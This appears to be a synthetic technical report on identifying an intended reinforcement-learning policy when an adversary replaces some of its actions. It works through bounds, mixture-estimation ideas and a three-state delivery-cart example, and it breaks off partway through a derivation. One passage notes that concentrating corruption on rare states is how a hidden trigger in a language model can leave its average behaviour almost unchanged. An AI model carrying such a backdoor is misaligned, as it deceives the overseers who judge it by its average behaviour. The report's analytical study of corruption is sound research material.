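# Recovering a benign policy from a corrupted one in reinforcement learning

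## The problem, its terms and the kinds of adversary

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with agents that act over many steps and collect rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action an agent might take in each state. In the problem of recovering a benign policy from a corrupted one, an observer watches an agent whose behaviour mixes an intended policy with actions inserted by an adversary, and tries to work out the intended policy. The adversary's actions are not labelled. Often several quite different benign policies, each paired with a suitable adversary, would have produced exactly the observed behaviour, and then further observation cannot show which one is real. The number of such policies depends on what the adversary is allowed to do.

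The problem arises when a learner imitates an imperfect teacher. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that learns from a larger model that still makes occasional mistakes, or from human text with typos. The problem also arises when someone tampers with training data. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues), an adversary can rewrite a fixed fraction of the records from which a system learns human preferences. A third setting is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Some alignment proposals, such as reliability amplification, start with an agent that is benign most of the time and try to build a more dependable one from it.

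### States, actions and return

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode starts in some initial state and runs for H steps, where H is the horizon. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and J(π) is the average return of a policy π. Sriraman and colleagues work in this setting and also let a policy depend on the step number, which has the same effect as including the step number in the state.

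A small example is enough for most purposes. A delivery cart moves between three places in a row, which are a hall, a ramp and a loading dock. It has three actions: forward, wait and back. It starts in the hall and earns a reward of 1 for moving from the ramp into the dock. Once in the dock, it stays there whatever action it takes. All other rewards are 0, and the horizon is 3 steps. The benign policy is to go forward everywhere. If nobody interferes, the cart reaches the dock in two steps, with one step left, and its return is 1.

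### The mixture formula

Now add an adversary. At each step it throws out the action that the benign policy has picked, with probability η, and puts in an action of its own. Write μ for the corrupted policy, the one the observer sees. Then, for every state s and action a,

μ(a | s) = (1 − η) · π(a | s) + η · ν(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the benign policy takes action a in state s. The corruption rate η is the probability that an action is replaced. It can be 0 but must be below 1, because at 1 no action would come from π. The corruption distribution ν(a | s) is the probability that a replacement in state s is action a. The observer often doesn't know η and has only an upper bound α, with η ≤ α < 1.

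Suppose that η is 0.1 in the cart's case and that every replacement is "wait". The observer then sees the cart go forward nine times in ten, in the hall and on the ramp alike, and wait the tenth time. The cart still gets to the dock if at least two of its three steps are forward ones, which happens with probability 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, so its average return drops only from 1 to 0.972. (These figures, like the other calculations with the cart, follow from the definitions.)

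The corruption rate η is the share of actions the adversary replaces, which can be larger than the share that look wrong. If η is 0.3 and ν picks evenly among the three actions, one replacement in three is "forward", which the cart would have done anyway, so only 20 per cent of actions come out different.

Sriraman and colleagues start from this formula, with a constant η and a ν that may vary with the state and the step. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, had used the same mixture for a different problem, in which the agent knows its own policy and looks for one that earns a good return even against the worst possible ν. (They write α for the probability of replacement; here α is the cap on that probability.) They also study a gentler disturbance, in which the adversary adds its own action to the agent's in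 fixed proportion instead of replacing it. They compare replacement to a sudden push on a robot, and addition to a constant force. In the additive case the executed action may be one that neither party chose, so the formula above doesn't describe it.

### Three kinds of adversary

So far nothing limits what η and ν may depend on. Papers differ in what they mean by a "random" or "Markov" adversary, and the definitions here are chosen for this report.

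- *Random adversary*: it replaces actions at one rate η in every state, and its replacements come from one distribution ν(a), whatever the state and whatever the benign policy was about to do. It needs to see nothing at all.
- *Markov adversary*: it sees the current state and chooses ν(a | s) to suit, with no memory of earlier steps. In the constant-rate version η is the same everywhere. In the state-dependent version the adversary also chooses a rate η(s) for each state, anywhere between 0 and the cap α, and η(s) takes the place of η in the formula.
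- *Whole-episode corruption*: chance decides once, at the start of an episode, who acts. With probability ε an adversarial policy acts at every step, and otherwise the benign policy does.

A Markov adversary may know the benign policy and the transition rule beforehand and plan against both, but it has no record of the episode so far. "Markov" also means memoryless in robust control, though the adversary there has a different role. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a Markov adversary chooses the distribution of the next state and ignores everything before the current state and action. *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024) has a similar definition, and reserves the term "time-homogeneous" for an adversary whose rule also stays the same from one step to the next.

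Every random adversary is a Markov adversary that ignores the current state. An observer who has to allow for Markov adversaries must therefore consider every possibility that a random adversary would leave open, and perhaps many more. For example, a random adversary that changes the cart's "forward" to "wait" a tenth of the time does so at the same rate in the hall and on the ramp, whereas a Markov adversary could do so only on the ramp.

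In the extreme case, the adversary has full control in some states. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* gives an example. DIRL, or delegative inverse reinforcement learning, is an alignment proposal in which a learner can hand decisions to an adviser, and the example has a set of corrupt states where the adviser's behaviour becomes arbitrary. In these states η(s) = 1, which a cap below 1 would exclude. The benign policy's share in the formula, 1 − η(s), is zero there, so behaviour in such a state carries no information about what the benign policy would do.

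Whole-episode corruption can look the same as step-by-step corruption if one counts only first moves. If ε is 0.1 and the adversarial policy always waits, the cart goes forward from the hall on its first step with probability 0.9 in both cases. But its average return is 0.9 under whole-episode corruption, compared with 0.972 under step-by-step corruption, because an episode corrupted throughout never reaches the dock. Under whole-episode corruption, a second "wait" is also certain after the first, since the adversary must be in charge, whereas under step-by-step corruption its probability stays at 0.1. Earlier actions in a wholly corrupted episode therefore carry information about who is acting, which a single mixture for each state can't express.

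The length of the episode also matters. With step-by-step corruption at rate η, the chance that an episode of H steps contains no replacement is (1 − η)^H. For η = 0.1, that is about 73 per cent when H is 3 and about 0.5 per cent when H is 50. Under whole-episode corruption at the same rate, nine episodes in ten are untouched, whatever their length. The observer may still be unable to tell which ones, because an adversarial policy can copy the benign one until the step at which a deviation does most harm.

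*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) also has an adversary that acts episode by episode, but this one has more information. Before each episode, it learns which policy the learner is about to use and sees the record of past episodes, then decides whether and how to interfere. It tampers with the environment and leaves the learner's policy intact, so there is no benign policy to recover.

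### Does it matter whether the adversary sees the action first?

None of the definitions gives the adversary a look at the action it is about to replace. Suppose it has one. It still replaces at a constant rate η, but when the benign policy has picked b it puts in a with probability κ(a | s, b). Average over the benign policy's choices, and the corrupted policy is

μ(a | s) = (1 − η) · π(a | s) + η · Σ_b π(b | s) · κ(a | s, b).

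This is the old formula with the sum in place of ν. A Markov adversary that knows π could have chosen that ν directly, so letting it see the benign action leaves the observer no worse off. Seeing the action does make a difference for the random adversary. For example, the rule "replace forward by wait, and anything else by forward" does not depend on the state, but the resulting ν varies with the state whenever π does. The definition therefore requires the random adversary's noise to be independent of both the state and the benign action.

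The order of moves can matter a good deal when a learner has to act during an attack rather than just observe it. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies a hidden coalition that overwrites actions inside a team. If the coalition sees the planned action first, the learner has an optimal policy that is deterministic. If the coalition has to commit beforehand, the best policy may need to randomise. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) finds something similar when an adversary corrupts rewards in repeated one-step decisions. Against an adversary that sees the chosen action, the unavoidable loss from corruption grows like d times the total corruption, where d is the number of features that describe an action. Against one that doesn't see it, the loss grows like √d times the total, but only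 for learners that randomise. The reason is presumably the same in both cases, since randomising helps only if the adversary has to commit before it sees the outcome.

A similar contrast exists in statistics, where an adaptive adversary looks at a sample of n data points and then alters up to a fraction η of them, while an oblivious one must choose a nearby distribution before the sample is drawn. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) argues for the claim in its title. So whether an adversary that sees more is harder to deal with depends on the task.

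### What would count as an answer

Suppose the observer has watched long enough to know μ exactly in every state. The consistent set contains every benign policy that could have produced μ under the stated corruption model, meaning that the formula holds for some permitted rate and some permitted ν. The benign policy is identifiable if this set has exactly one member. The cart's benign policy may not be identifiable. An observer who sees 90 per cent "forward" and 10 per cent "wait", and who knows neither η nor ν, can't tell whether an adversary added the waits or the designers wanted a cart that sometimes pauses.

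Econometricians have long distinguished identifiability from sample complexity, which is the amount of data needed to get within a given error of the answer. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from the point that inference always requires assumptions about the population and the sampling process as well as data. Earlier, Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, observed that the usual assumptions of robust statistics don't identify the quantities people want to estimate, but showed that one can often still bound them. Similarly, a consistent set with many members may still rule out a great deal.

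The two questions can come apart in either direction. A thousand observations of the cart in the hall fix the figure of 90 per cent to within a point or so. That is cheap, and it leaves the ambiguity where it was. Now suppose instead that the observer knows both η and ν. Then it can solve the formula for the benign policy:

π(a | s) = (μ(a | s) − η · ν(a | s)) / (1 − η).

There is one solution, so the policy is identifiable in every state where the observer knows μ. But dividing by 1 − η magnifies errors. At η = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the estimate of μ becomes an error of about 0.1 in the estimate of π.

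The amount of data needed also depends on how the observer collects it. Recorded demonstrations are fixed trajectories of the corrupted policy, so the observer sees only the states that this policy, with its replacements, reached. With live queries, the observer runs its own policy and asks what the corrupted policy would do in each state the observer reaches. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recorded demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when η and ν are known, while the number of live queries needed grows only polynomially.

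The cart's owner might be content with any policy that earns about the same return as the benign one. Such policies are easy to find. The cart could, for instance, wait once and then go forward twice, or do anything at all after reaching the dock. But this approach requires knowing the reward, and in imitation the learner typically sees only behaviour. It can instead aim for a policy whose episodes resemble the benign policy's. Sriraman and colleagues measure the resemblance by the Hellinger distance, D = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)², where P and Q are the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible episode and the sum runs over all episodes. If no episode can return more than R, a theorem they take from earlier work bounds the benign policy's advantage in return by a constant times R(√D + D). Conversely, for any two policies there is some reward under which the loss is at least a constant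 fraction of D. To guarantee a small loss under every reward, the learner therefore has to come close to the benign policy, at least in the states that episodes reach.

If the reward is known, however, a large consistent set may do no harm. Its members might all earn about the same return, or one policy might do well enough whichever member is the real one. The ambiguity does harm when the members' returns differ widely and a policy that would be good if one member were the real one would be bad if another were.

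## Worked constructions for one decision: which benign choices fit the observed behaviour

The cart is on the ramp with one step left, so there is only one decision to explain. An observer has watched this decision often enough to know the exact probabilities, which are 0.7 for going forward, 0.2 for waiting and 0.1 for going back. The problem is to work out how much of this behaviour the designers intended.

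With one state and one step, the three kinds of adversary come to the same thing. A Markov adversary has only one state to look at, so its ν is a single distribution over three actions, just like a random adversary's. And to corrupt the whole episode is to corrupt one action. The mixture formula then no longer needs to mention the state:

μ(a) = (1 − η) · π(a) + η · ν(a).

### A ceiling for each action

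Suppose that the observer knows the cap α and nothing else about the adversary. Then a policy π belongs to the consistent set exactly when

π(a) ≤ μ(a) / (1 − α) for every action a.

If π is the benign policy and η is the real corruption rate, then π contributes (1 − η) · π(a) to μ(a), the observed probability of a. The adversary can only add to that, so μ(a) is at least (1 − η) · π(a). Since η is at most α, μ(a) is at least (1 − α) · π(a), and dividing by 1 − α gives π(a) ≤ μ(a) / (1 − α).

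For the other direction, take any π that satisfies the inequality, set the rate to α and let the adversary supply whatever is missing:

ν(a) = (μ(a) − (1 − α) · π(a)) / α.

The inequality guarantees that none of these numbers is negative, and they add up to (1 − (1 − α)) / α = 1. So ν is a proper distribution, and together with π it produces exactly the observed μ. (If α is 0, nothing is missing and π is simply μ.)

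Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, the working paper behind their 1995 article, prove a general version for survey data with errors. If a set of outcomes has observed probability Q and at most a share α of the data is wrong, the true probability lies between (Q − α)/(1 − α) and Q/(1 − α), cut off at 0 and 1. They show that these bounds are tight, so narrowing them requires further assumptions. They also note that an outcome with observed probability zero must have true probability zero, so if the observer never sees the cart go back, the benign policy never goes back, whatever the cap.

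With α = 0.3, the ceilings for the cart are 1 for forward, 0.286 for waiting and 0.143 for going back. The policy (1, 0, 0), which always goes forward, fits if the adversary's replacements are waits two times in three and backward moves one time in three. The policy (0.571, 0.286, 0.143) also fits if every replacement is "forward". In that case the designers wanted a hesitant cart and the adversary makes it less hesitant, which the formula allows because it doesn't require the adversary to do harm.

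A range of candidates lies between these two. A candidate can wait with any probability up to 0.286, go back with any probability up to 0.143, and go forward with the remaining probability. The observed policy is itself a candidate, since a cap on the corruption rate allows a rate of zero.

How large the region is depends heavily on the cap. These are the ranges for the cart, worked out from the bounds above:

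| Cap α | Forward | Wait | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.667 to 0.778 | 0.111 to 0.222 | 0 to 0.111 |
| 0.3 | 0.571 to 1 | 0 to 0.286 | 0 to 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.667 | 0 to 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

At a cap of 0.1, the observer learns that the designers meant the cart to wait at least one time in nine. At 0.3, the only deterministic candidate is "always forward", so an observer who knew that the benign policy was deterministic could identify it. The theorems on recovery build on this. At 0.9, every policy fits, so the observer learns nothing from the observations.

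With a cap of 0.7, the adversary and the benign policy can swap roles. The observed behaviour could come from a benign policy that always goes forward and an adversary that waits or goes back at rate 0.3, or from a benign policy that only waits or goes back and an adversary that pushes the cart forward at rate 0.7. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) encounter the same swap in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, where each of two classes of training examples contains some mislabelled members of the other. They exclude it by assuming that the two shares of mislabelled examples add up to less than 1. For the cart, a cap below one half would exclude it.

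### An adversary that picks its moments

In the mixture formula, the adversary intervenes at the same rate whichever action the benign policy picked. Horowitz and Manski call this contaminated sampling, and distinguish it from corrupted sampling, in which the probability of an error may depend on the true value. The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) makes the same distinction.

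If the adversary has to replace actions at a constant rate, letting it see the benign action doesn't widen the range of benign policies that fit the observed behaviour. If it may choose when to replace an action, the range becomes much wider. Suppose the benign policy is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), so the cart should wait half the time. The adversary leaves "forward" and "back" alone and turns three waits in five into forward moves. It replaces 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of all actions, and the observer again sees 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The mixture formula with a cap of 0.3 ruled out this benign policy because its probability of waiting is above 0.286.

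Horowitz and Manski show that in the corrupted case the true probability of any set of outcomes can differ from the observed one by as much as α in either direction. For the cart, the range for waiting grows to between 0 and 0.5, and for going back to between 0 and 0.4. The guarantee about unseen actions also no longer holds. A benign policy might go back three times in ten, and if an adversary replaced every instance, going back would never appear in the observed behaviour. The earlier ceiling on each action therefore holds only if the adversary decides when to intervene without regard to the action the benign policy chose, though it may choose the replacement with care.

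### Subtracting noise of a known kind

If the observer also knows that the adversary replaces actions at a rate of exactly 0.3 and chooses replacements uniformly from the three actions, only one benign policy fits the mixture formula. The noise contributes 0.1 to the observed probability of each action. Subtracting it leaves 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and dividing by 0.7 gives the benign policy (0.857, 0.143, 0).

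Physicists do the same with radiation detectors. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that records gamma rays from both a source, such as caesium-137, and the background. Physicists know the source's energy spectrum from the laboratory. If they also know what share of the recorded rays came from the source, they can subtract the source's contribution from the recorded spectrum and rescale the rest to get the background spectrum.

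Subtraction sometimes shows that an assumption about the noise is false. If the observer thought the rate was 0.4, the noise would contribute 0.133 to each action, which is more than the 0.1 observed for "back". No benign policy is consistent with that, so either the assumed rate or the assumption of uniform noise must be wrong. With limited data, a small negative result can also be an accident of sampling. If the cart happened to go back in 9 per cent of the recorded cases instead of 10, subtraction at rate 0.3 would give "back" a probability of −0.014, which would be only weak evidence against the assumptions.

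Many false beliefs are undetectable, though. If the benign policy is "always forward" and the adversary waits two times in three and goes back one time in three, the observed probabilities are still 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An observer who wrongly believes in uniform noise at rate 0.3 performs the same subtraction, gets a plausible policy that waits one time in seven, and has no way to discover that it is wrong.

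### Known noise at an unknown rate

It is perhaps more realistic that the observer knows what the noise looks like but not how often it strikes. If the noise is uniform, each rate η gives its own answer:

π_η(a) = (μ(a) − η/3) / (1 − η).

Every η from 0 to 0.3 that the cap allows yields a proper policy. At η = 0 the benign policy is the observed (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). At η = 0.15 it is (0.765, 0.176, 0.059), and at η = 0.3 it is (0.857, 0.143, 0). Beyond 0.3 the probability of going back would be negative. The candidates now form a line segment instead of the earlier two-dimensional region, and the probability of waiting is between 0.143 and 0.2.

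Statisticians call finding the noise rate in such a case mixture proportion estimation. Zhu and colleagues explain that the rate isn't unique because, in any account that fits, one can count some of the noise as part of the unknown component without changing the mixture. The data do fix the largest possible share of noise, which is the smallest ratio of observed probability to noise probability. For the cart, the ratios are 2.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so the largest possible rate is 0.3. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) likewise concludes that the most the data can determine is this maximum, unless one already knows the true share or the unknown component.

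To get from a maximum noise rate to a single policy, most methods assume irreducibility, which means that the benign policy is not itself a mixture of the noise and some other policy. With finitely many actions, this means that the noise sometimes produces an action that the benign policy never takes. The observer can then keep removing noise until some action's probability reaches zero. For the cart, this happens to "back" at η = 0.3 and leaves the policy (0.857, 0.143, 0). The observer doesn't need to know beforehand which action the benign policy avoids. Here it can't be "wait", because removing enough uniform noise to eliminate waiting takes a rate of 0.6, which would make the probability of going back negative.

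Blanchard and colleagues call the analogous solution in their problem "maximally denoised". It uses the most total noise compatible with the data and makes the two underlying classes as different as possible. Choosing it by default is justified only if the hidden component is irreducible. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures* lists irreducibility among the assumptions that can't be tested directly, and adds that finite samples make it even harder to certify that a probability is exactly zero.

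When irreducibility is false, a method that assumes it will always settle on too high a rate, however much data it gets. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 and the benign policy is (0.741, 0.185, 0.074), so the designers did want the cart to go back now and then. The method will settle on a rate of 0.3 and return a policy under which the cart never goes back. Zhu and colleagues accept that irreducibility is reasonable in many classification tasks, but describe three applications where it fails. In one of them, the radiation example, the background typically covers all the energies that the source emits, so it corresponds to a benign policy that takes every action the noise takes.

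Their remedy is information about individual cases. Knowing what share of a single outcome's occurrences came from the known component is enough. For the cart, an engineer might check the logs of backward moves and find that half were replacements. The noise then accounts for 0.05 of the observed 0.1. Since uniform noise contributes η/3 to each action, η must be 0.15, and the benign policy is (0.765, 0.176, 0.059). If the engineer can establish only that at most 80 per cent of the backward moves were replacements, η is at most 0.24. Observations of other states can also narrow the range if the same noise affects them.

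Stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". An observer who assumes only that the corruption rate is at most 0.3 can narrow the benign policy to a region. Adding the assumption of uniform noise at a rate of exactly 0.3 narrows it to a point, but that point is only as credible as the reasons for believing in that noise and that rate.

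### The same noise at two rates

Sriraman and colleagues give a general example of the ambiguity in an appendix. There is one state and one step. The benign policy π* always takes a particular action a*, and ν is any corruption distribution. For any rate η no greater than α, they define a rival policy

π = [(1 − α)/(1 − η)] · π* + [(α − η)/(1 − η)] · ν.

A short calculation is enough to fully check the claim that π* corrupted at rate α produces exactly the same observed behaviour as π corrupted at rate η.

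1. The two weights are non-negative, because η ≤ α < 1. They add up to (1 − α + α − η)/(1 − η) = 1, so π is a proper policy.
2. Corrupting π* at rate α gives (1 − α) · π* + α · ν.
3. Corrupting π at rate η gives (1 − η) · π + η · ν. Multiplying π by 1 − η cancels the denominators, which leaves (1 − α) · π* + (α − η) · ν + η · ν.
4. The last two terms add up to α · ν, so the results of steps 2 and 3 are the same.

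For the cart, let a* be "forward", ν be (0, 2/3, 1/3), α be 0.3 and η be 0.1. The rival policy is then (0.778, 0.148, 0.074). Corrupting it at rate 0.1 gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and so does corrupting "always forward" at rate 0.3.

Both accounts have the same noise ν, so knowing ν wouldn't tell an observer which one is correct. The ambiguity comes entirely from the rate, and the rival policy belongs to a one-parameter family of the kind described above. The rival always puts some probability on a*, so it must be stochastic unless it is π* itself. The example therefore shows that an observer can fail to identify a deterministic benign policy, but it doesn't show that an observer could confuse two deterministic policies.

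How different are the two candidates' returns? Write r* for the reward of a* and r_ν for the average reward of an action drawn from ν. From the definition of π,

J(π*) − J(π) = [(α − η)/(1 − η)] · (r* − r_ν).

On the ramp, going forward earns 1 and the other actions earn 0, so the gap between the two returns is (0.2/0.9) × 1 = 0.222. If rolling back also ruins the cargo, for a reward of −20, the noise's average reward falls to −6.67, the rival's return is −0.704, and the gap grows to 1.704. When ν is worse than a*, the gap is largest at η = 0, where it equals α times the difference in rewards. With a modest cap, the two returns can therefore be far apart only if the noise's average reward is far below the reward of a*.

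Sriraman and colleagues remark that if J(π*) is much greater than J(π), nobody can learn a policy that performs well without further assumptions, but the gap alone doesn't establish this. A learner that always went forward would earn J(π*) in either case, and would outperform its teacher if π were the real benign policy. Learning is difficult because an imitator doesn't see the reward. It must allow for the possibility that waiting is the more valuable action, which would make π better than always going forward.

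### What the ambiguity costs

An observer that knows the reward can calculate the range of the candidates' returns using Horowitz and Manski's bound on averages. It sorts the observed actions by reward, discards the share α with the highest rewards and rescales the rest. The average reward of what remains is the lowest return any candidate could have. Discarding the share α with the lowest rewards instead gives the highest. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) still relies on the same result.

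For the ramp with rewards 1, 0 and 0 and a cap of 0.3, the candidates' returns range from 0.571 to 1. With ruined cargo at −20, they range from −2.29 to 1. But if the rewards were 1, 0.98 and 0.97, every candidate's return would be between 0.99 and 1, so any of them would be acceptable and there would be little reason to work out which one the designers intended.

These bounds are finite, even though robust statistics treats the average as a standard example of a quantity that a small share of bad data can shift without limit. Horowitz and Manski explain that the two fields hold different things fixed. In robust statistics, the analyst fixes the truth and considers what data an adversary might produce, whereas the observer here already has the data and considers which truths could be consistent with them.

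Suppose next that the observer doesn't know the reward but trusts that the benign policy only takes actions that are optimal under that reward. Any action with an observed probability above α has a positive probability under every candidate, and forward, at 0.7, is above the α of 0.3. So forward is an optimal action whichever candidate is real, and a learner that always goes forward loses nothing. If the designers did want the cart to wait sometimes, waiting must be exactly as good as going forward, since their policy is assumed to be optimal.

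Without that trust, some loss is unavoidable. If rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, the most a learner can lose by playing the wrong policy is its total shortfall in probability across the actions it takes less often than the real policy does. Always going forward could lose 0.429, if the real policy is (0.571, 0.286, 0.143). Copying the observed behaviour could lose 0.3, if the real policy is "always forward". A policy halfway between these two candidates, (0.786, 0.143, 0.071), never loses more than 0.214. No policy can guarantee a smaller maximum loss, because the two candidates are 0.429 apart and any policy is at least half that distance from one of them.

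The learner has no safe choice if no action occurs more often than the cap on how often the adversary can act. Suppose that the cart goes forward half the time and back half the time, and that the cap is 0.5. The benign policy could then be "always forward" or "always back". If the designers wanted the cart to go forward, going forward earns 1 and going back earns 0. If they wanted it to go back, the rewards are reversed. A learner that tosses a coin loses 0.5 on average in either case, and a learner that favours one direction loses more than that if it favours the wrong one. More observations of the same decision wouldn't reduce this loss.

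## Worked constructions for many states and steps: random, Markov and whole-episode corruption

The three kinds of adversary begin to differ once the observer can watch the agent in several states, or over several steps of one episode. As before, the observer knows the observed probabilities exactly, and any calculation without a named source follows from the definitions. The benign policy has no memory, so its behavior depends only on the current state.

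### Pooling evidence across states

Suppose the designers want the cart to go forward in the hall and wait on the ramp, where an attendant unloads it. A random adversary replaces one action in five, drawing each replacement from the distribution ν = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over forward, wait and back. In every state, it therefore contributes 0.2 × ν = (0.1, 0.06, 0.04) to the observed probabilities, and the benign policy contributes the other 0.8.

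| State | Forward | Wait | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Ramp | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Lowest | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

An observer can recover the rate η, the noise ν and the benign policy from these figures without a cap or any prior knowledge of the noise. The benign policy's term in the mixture formula can't be negative, so μ(a | s) is at least ην(a), and it equals ην(a) exactly where the benign policy avoids a. If the benign policy avoids each action in at least one state, the lowest observed probability of each action is ην(a). These minima add up to η, because ν adds up to 1. Here they add up to 0.2, and dividing them by 0.2 gives the noise, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Subtracting the minima from the observed probabilities and dividing by 0.8 gives the benign policy, in which the cart always goes forward in the hall and always waits on the ramp.

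The closest published parallel concerns classifiers that learn from examples with some wrong labels. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, assume that some example is certain to be positive and another is certain to be negative. The noise rates then follow from the lowest and highest observed probabilities of a positive label. With two labels, the highest probability of one is 1 minus the lowest probability of the other, so this is the same rule with two actions. They also show that this assumption is equivalent to the mutual irreducibility that Blanchard and colleagues require, which means that neither class can be written as a mixture containing the other.

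If the benign policy gives some action a positive probability in every state, each action's minimum is only an upper limit on its noise, which could be as low as zero. The table above would look the same if the noise never produced "back", the rate were 0.16, and the designers wanted the cart to go back about one time in 21 in both places. But the observer still has only three unknown numbers, one for each action, even with two hundred states.

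A deterministic benign policy meets the condition if it takes different actions in at least two states. The original cart doesn't meet it, because it goes forward everywhere. The observer sees the same action probabilities in the hall and on the ramp, so the minima add up to 1 and the observer learns no more than from a single decision. An observer who has a cap would notice the problem, since the minima can add up to more than the cap only if there is an action that the benign policy sometimes takes in every state.

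Pooling also needs a lot of data, because the lowest of many estimates is usually too low. If the cart avoids going back in 100 states, and the observer observes each state 1,000 times, the estimates scatter around the true 0.04 with a standard deviation of about 0.006, and the lowest will typically be near 0.025. Similarly, *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* points out that, for labels, the range assumption and a majority of correct labels don't together guarantee any particular speed of convergence.

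### When the noise differs from state to state

A Markov adversary can defeat pooling without changing its rate. With the same benign policy and the same η of 0.2, suppose every replacement in the hall is "wait" and every replacement on the ramp is "back". The observer now sees (0.8, 0.2, 0) in the hall and (0, 0.8, 0.2) on the ramp. The minima are 0, 0.2 and 0, which sum to 0.2, so an observer who pools gets the rate right. After subtraction, the observer correctly recovers "always forward" for the hall, but gets (0, 0.75, 0.25) for the ramp. That policy rolls the cart back one time in four, although the designers wanted it only to wait. The observer can't detect the error, because a random adversary whose replacement is always "wait", paired with a cart that is meant to roll back that often, would produce the same figures.

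*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives formulas that explain the difference between uniform noise and noise that varies between examples. If the noise is the same for all examples, the observed probability of a positive label is a scaled and shifted version of the true probability, and its smallest and largest values determine the scale and shift. If labels flip at a rate f that varies between examples, a true probability u becomes (1 − 2f) · u + f. The scale and shift then vary too, and the noise on one example doesn't determine the noise on another.

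Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, accept that such noise is unidentifiable and add the assumption that similar examples have similar noise. A version for policies is easy to derive. Suppose that the adversary's contribution to an action differs by at most δ between any two states, and that for each action there is some state where the benign policy never takes it. Then the pooled minimum for an action is within δ of the adversary's contribution in every state. The assumption of similar noise may be reasonable for a faulty sensor whose errors change gradually with the light, but it is much harder to justify for an adversary that chooses which states to corrupt.

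Without pooling, the observer has to apply the one-decision ceilings to each state separately, and every new state adds unknowns. Knowing that the benign policy is deterministic helps a great deal, because with a cap of 0.2 the benign action must have an observed probability of at least 0.8, and only one action in each state can have that.

### A budget the adversary can concentrate

Tessler and colleagues let the adversary's replacements vary by state but fix the probability that it acts. An observer may know less, perhaps only how often the adversary acts on average.

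Consider an environment that draws one of 100 states uniformly at random at each step, regardless of the agent's earlier actions. There are four actions, the observer knows that the benign policy is deterministic, and the adversary replaces at most 5 per cent of actions on average. If the adversary spreads its replacements evenly across states, the benign action keeps at least 95 per cent of the probability in every state, no other action has more than 5 per cent, and exactly one deterministic policy fits.

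But the adversary could instead replace every action in five states and leave the other 95 alone, which is also 5 per cent on average. If it always puts in the same action in a given state, the observer sees an agent that never varies and shows no sign of corruption. Any deterministic policy that differs from the observed one in at most five states could then be the benign one. There are C(100, k) ways to choose k states, where C(100, k) counts the possible selections, and three other actions in each. The total is

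Σ C(100, k) · 3^k for k from 0 to 5 = 18,616,897,336,

or about 1.86 × 10^10. About 98 per cent of these policies differ from the observed one in exactly five states. More data can't reduce the number.

Capping the corruption rate in each state, in addition to the 5 per cent average, removes most of the ambiguity. With a cap of one half, the adversary can at worst create an even split between two actions in ten states, so 2^10 = 1,024 policies fit. If the cap is any lower, only one policy fits.

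In this example, an adversary that concentrates its budget can do little harm. An observer who copies the observed policy is wrong in at most five states, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 0.05 per step. This limit holds only because the agent's actions don't affect which states come up. The original cart, which is meant to go forward everywhere, loses its whole return if the adversary turns it back on the ramp at the second step, because it then ends the episode on the ramp. That takes one replacement in three steps, whereas an adversary that could only make the cart wait would need two. Controlling a rare state also uses little of the budget. An adversary with a 5 per cent budget could control fifty states that each come up once in a thousand steps, which is why a hidden trigger in a language model can leave its average behaviour almost unchanged.

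Imitation research sometimes defines corruption by a total of this kind. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) lets the adversary pick any fraction below one half of the recorded state-action pairs and change them however it likes. Most of the data is then sound, but most of the data about a particular state may not be, because even an adversary limited to a much smaller fraction could rewrite everything recorded there.

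The adversary may instead be limited to a fixed number of interventions per episode. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) analyses an adversary that can change the transition probabilities only a limited number of times. The decision-maker's best policy then depends only on the current state and the remaining budget. A fixed limit also helps an observer recover a deterministic benign policy. If the adversary can replace at most K actions in an episode, any action that occurs more than K times in the same state during that episode must be the benign one, because the adversary couldn't have inserted all of them. Longer episodes therefore help if the agent keeps returning to the same states.

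### One draw for the whole episode

Under whole-episode corruption, each action is evidence about which policy is acting. Sriraman and colleagues leave corruption of whole trajectories to future work, but the basic formula has a short derivation. Let σ be the adversarial policy and w the probability, given the episode so far, that the benign policy is acting.

1. Before the first action, w is 1 − ε.
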